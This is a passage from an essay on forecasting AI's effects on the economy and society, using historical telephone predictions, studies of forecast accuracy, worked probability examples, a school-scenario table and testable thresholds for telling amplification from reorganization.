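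William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, had turned down Bell's patents two years earlier. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* points out that Western Union carried nearly 20 million messages in 1876, more than four times as many as a decade before. Extrapolating that trend gave Orton little reason to buy a rival device.

Grand predictions about society did poorly. John J. Carty, an AT&T engineer, correctly expected wireless telephone calls, but he also thought a world telephone system would give everyone a common language, or at least a common understanding of languages, and unite them in brotherhood. His prediction about wireless calls depended on physics and engineering, while the one about brotherhood also required people to stop fighting once they could talk to each other, and he gave no reason why they would.

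Some people predicted that the telephone would help the police, and others that it would help criminals. Pool noted that journalists and reformers, rather than telephone companies or police experts, had forecast that it would defeat crime. But the police and criminals could both use the telephone, so neither prediction was enough to show what would happen to crime. The same problem arises with AI in any contest between two sides, such as job applicants and the employers who screen them.

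A new arrangement can also work well and then lose to another technology. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary, on which subscribers could hear news and stock prices during the day and concerts and plays in the evening. It eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. People clearly wanted this kind of entertainment at home, but radio turned out to be a better way to provide it. Adoption can even reverse, as it did on American farms, where a million fewer had telephones in 1940 than in 1920.

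Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the brilliant and the ridiculous ones. Broader reviews are more useful. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists did no better in their own fields than other people did. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so this record is no reason to treat amplification as the safer assumption.

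Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in 1967. A panel judged about 80 percent of their forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, but less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing capability and cost, which forecasters could already see in 1967. The computer and communications forecasts were mostly about what engineers would be able to build, so their accuracy is good support for extrapolating AI's abilities and prices, but not its effects on society.

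### What changes if people reorganize

If reorganization takes time, weak early results say little about how large the effect will eventually be. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI will only amplify current work and that it will lead to reorganization with large gains. The chance of seeing little effect after five years might be 95 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. If there is in fact little effect after five years, the probability of reorganization falls only slightly:

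$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 46\%$

Weak results should count more against reorganization after 15 years. If reorganization had only a 30 percent chance of producing such weak results by then, its probability would fall to 24 percent. These percentages are invented, but a forecaster who believes in delayed gains has to choose some, because otherwise weak results could never lower the probability, however long they lasted.

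A model by Agrawal and colleagues leads to the same expectation. In it, AI gives firms a sudden supply of expertise for unusual problems, but managers have designed most work so that such problems rarely arise. Firms therefore underuse the expertise until they redesign the work. Its measured value would be low in the first few years, even if it later became very high.

Forecast ranges should also be wider. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' combined 80 percent range for yearly growth in 2025–29 was 0.7 to 4.6 percent. When they assumed rapid AI progress, the range was 1.2 to 6.4 percent, about a third wider. The range should include bad outcomes too, since reorganization can destroy practices that worked, as it seems to have done at older American factories.

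Forecasts by occupation are especially fragile. Economists in the survey expected blue-collar jobs to fall from 13 percent of the labor force to 8 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and care and service jobs to rise from 46 to 57 percent. These forecasts depend on the categories still describing what people do. Even over five years, the economists' views on which occupations would grow were not clearly related to a common measure of how many of each occupation's tasks AI could speed up. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that such measures describe what is technically possible and do not predict job losses. It may be safer to forecast what people will need, such as care for a sick parent, and then consider who or what could provide it.

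Change may also come in jumps, as it did with remote work and does in some of the economic models. Suppose 5 percent of a clinic's patients use home monitoring, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that insurers change their rules and the share rises to 50 percent. The chance that this happens within five years is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), so the average forecast is

5 + 0.41 × 45 ≈ 23 percent

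The share will be either 5 or 50 percent, so a clinic that hired enough staff for the average, 23 percent, would have far too many or far too few. It would do better to prepare a plan for each case and watch what insurers do.

### Combining trends and scenarios: schools

Given these problems, forecasters can mix methods, extrapolating AI's abilities and costs, where past forecasts have done fairly well, and using scenarios for how people will organize their activities around AI. Past forecasts about schools are a good example. Book and Frontani found that people in the early 1990s predicted that the internet would reach every classroom and improve education. Most classrooms in rich countries did get the internet, but most students still learn in classes grouped by age, on a fixed timetable.

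The numbers in this example are all invented. An AI tutor costs $1 an hour and a human tutor costs $40. If the AI tutor's price falls by 30 percent a year, it will cost 17 cents an hour after five years. If the price falls only half as fast, it will cost 44 cents. Both prices are far below $40, so a forecaster can be fairly sure that price will not be the main obstacle, even without knowing the exact trend. To judge whether the AI tutor will teach well enough, the forecaster would extrapolate a separate trend, preferably from trials that measure what students remember months later.

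The next step is to estimate the gain if schools stay as they are. Suppose teachers' pay is 60 percent of a school's costs, teachers spend 20 percent of their time on marking and preparation, and AI halves that time. The saving would be 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent of costs. A school would save this money only if it employed fewer teachers. Otherwise, teachers would each gain about half a day a week, which they could spend with students or resting.

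Then the forecaster describes other ways schools could work in 2036, what would have to change first, and how much more or less students would learn in a year.

| Arrangement in 2036 | What has to change first | Probability | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes, with less paperwork for teachers | Very little | 50% | +2% |
| Students practice with AI at their own pace while teachers work with small groups | Timetables, teacher training and grouping by age | 25% | +15% |
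| Students take exams when they are ready and can study with new kinds of providers | Exam rules and school funding | 10% | +30% |
| Students let AI do their assignments, and schools rely on supervised exams | How schools grade homework | 15% | −5% |

The average gain is 7 percent, but the most likely gain is 2 percent. Most of the average comes from the second and third arrangements, which together have a 35 percent chance. News about timetables and exam rules should therefore change the forecast more than news about a slightly better AI tutor. Since governments usually set exam rules for many schools at once, the third arrangement could arrive suddenly after years with no visible progress.

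Writing out the arrangements also shows functions that a list of teaching tasks would miss, such as looking after children while their parents work. Even if students learned everything in half the time, most families would still need somewhere safe for them to spend the rest of the day. The school day might stay the same length and include more sport or music, which test scores would not capture.

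The probabilities remain guesses, and two forecasters could fill in the table very differently, but they could at least see where they disagreed and what evidence might change their minds. A real forecast should also leave some probability for arrangements nobody has thought of, since someone planning the future of the telephone newspaper in 1893 would probably not have listed radio.

### Can reorganization explain away any result?

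Skeptics raise the serious objection that if AI has little effect, believers can always say the reorganization has not happened yet. Solow made this complaint about computers in 1987, and it applies equally to forecasts that AI will follow electricity.

Even if AI's productivity gains take time, signs of reorganization should appear first. Firms have to spend money on redesign, change people's duties and close or merge departments. If none of this is happening, nobody can reasonably claim that large gains are on the way.

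Even the productivity J-curve can hide only so much growth, and that limit can be tested. Suppose hidden investment is 5 percent of true output, capital grows by 3 percent a year and official TFP by 1 percent. By the formula given earlier, hidden investment would have to grow by 24 percent a year to hide one extra percentage point of TFP growth, since 0.05 × (24 − 3 − 1) = 1. After five years it would have nearly tripled. Surveys of what firms spend on training, consultants and redesign should detect an increase that large. If they do not, the J-curve is a poor explanation for weak official TFP growth.

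A forecaster can also name dates and measures in advance. The thresholds below are judgment calls, chosen for a forecaster who expects AI to reorganize much of the American economy by the mid-2030s.

| Date | Measure and starting point | Evidence for reorganization | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Firms using AI that say it only helps workers with existing tasks (two-thirds in winter 2025–26) | Below 50% | Above 60% |
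| End of 2030 | Managers as a share of staff at startups built around AI (about 15% lower than at similar startups) | Still at least 10% lower among firms that have grown past 200 employees | No difference at that size |
| End of 2035 | TFP growth, averaged over five years (about 1% a year in 2025) | At least 2% a year | Below 1.2% a year |
| Mid-2036 | Medicare's ten-year test of paying for patients' results | Medicare makes it permanent and most eligible patients take part | Medicare goes back to paying mainly for visits |

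The productivity thresholds come from the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which economists expected TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year in the late 2020s, or 2 percent with rapid AI progress. Most of the other measures in the table concern how people organize work, because productivity alone can't show whether AI is amplifying current life or reorganizing society. A boom could come from amplification, since the updated version of Acemoglu's calculation produced an extra 0.6 points a year without any reorganization. Measured productivity could also stay low during a reorganization because, as Agrawal and colleagues discuss, official statistics miss free digital services and improvements in quality.

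The first test works only if the Census Bureau asks the same question again. The bureau has changed its wording about AI more than once, so a forecaster should record the exact question and choose a substitute now in case the bureau drops it. The Medicare test could fail for political reasons, and a payment rule could succeed even if AI contributed little. No single test should decide the result, but a forecast that fails both the first and third tests has failed, regardless of the other two.

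Its author could then predict reorganization by 2045 instead, but that would be a new forecast and should start with a lower probability than the old one.

People who predict amplification should meet the same standard. If AI changes most workers' duties and new firms take customers from old ones, they cannot describe the result as the same work done faster. Both sides should also make separate forecasts for each industry, so that a reorganized software company does not count as evidence that hospitals have changed.
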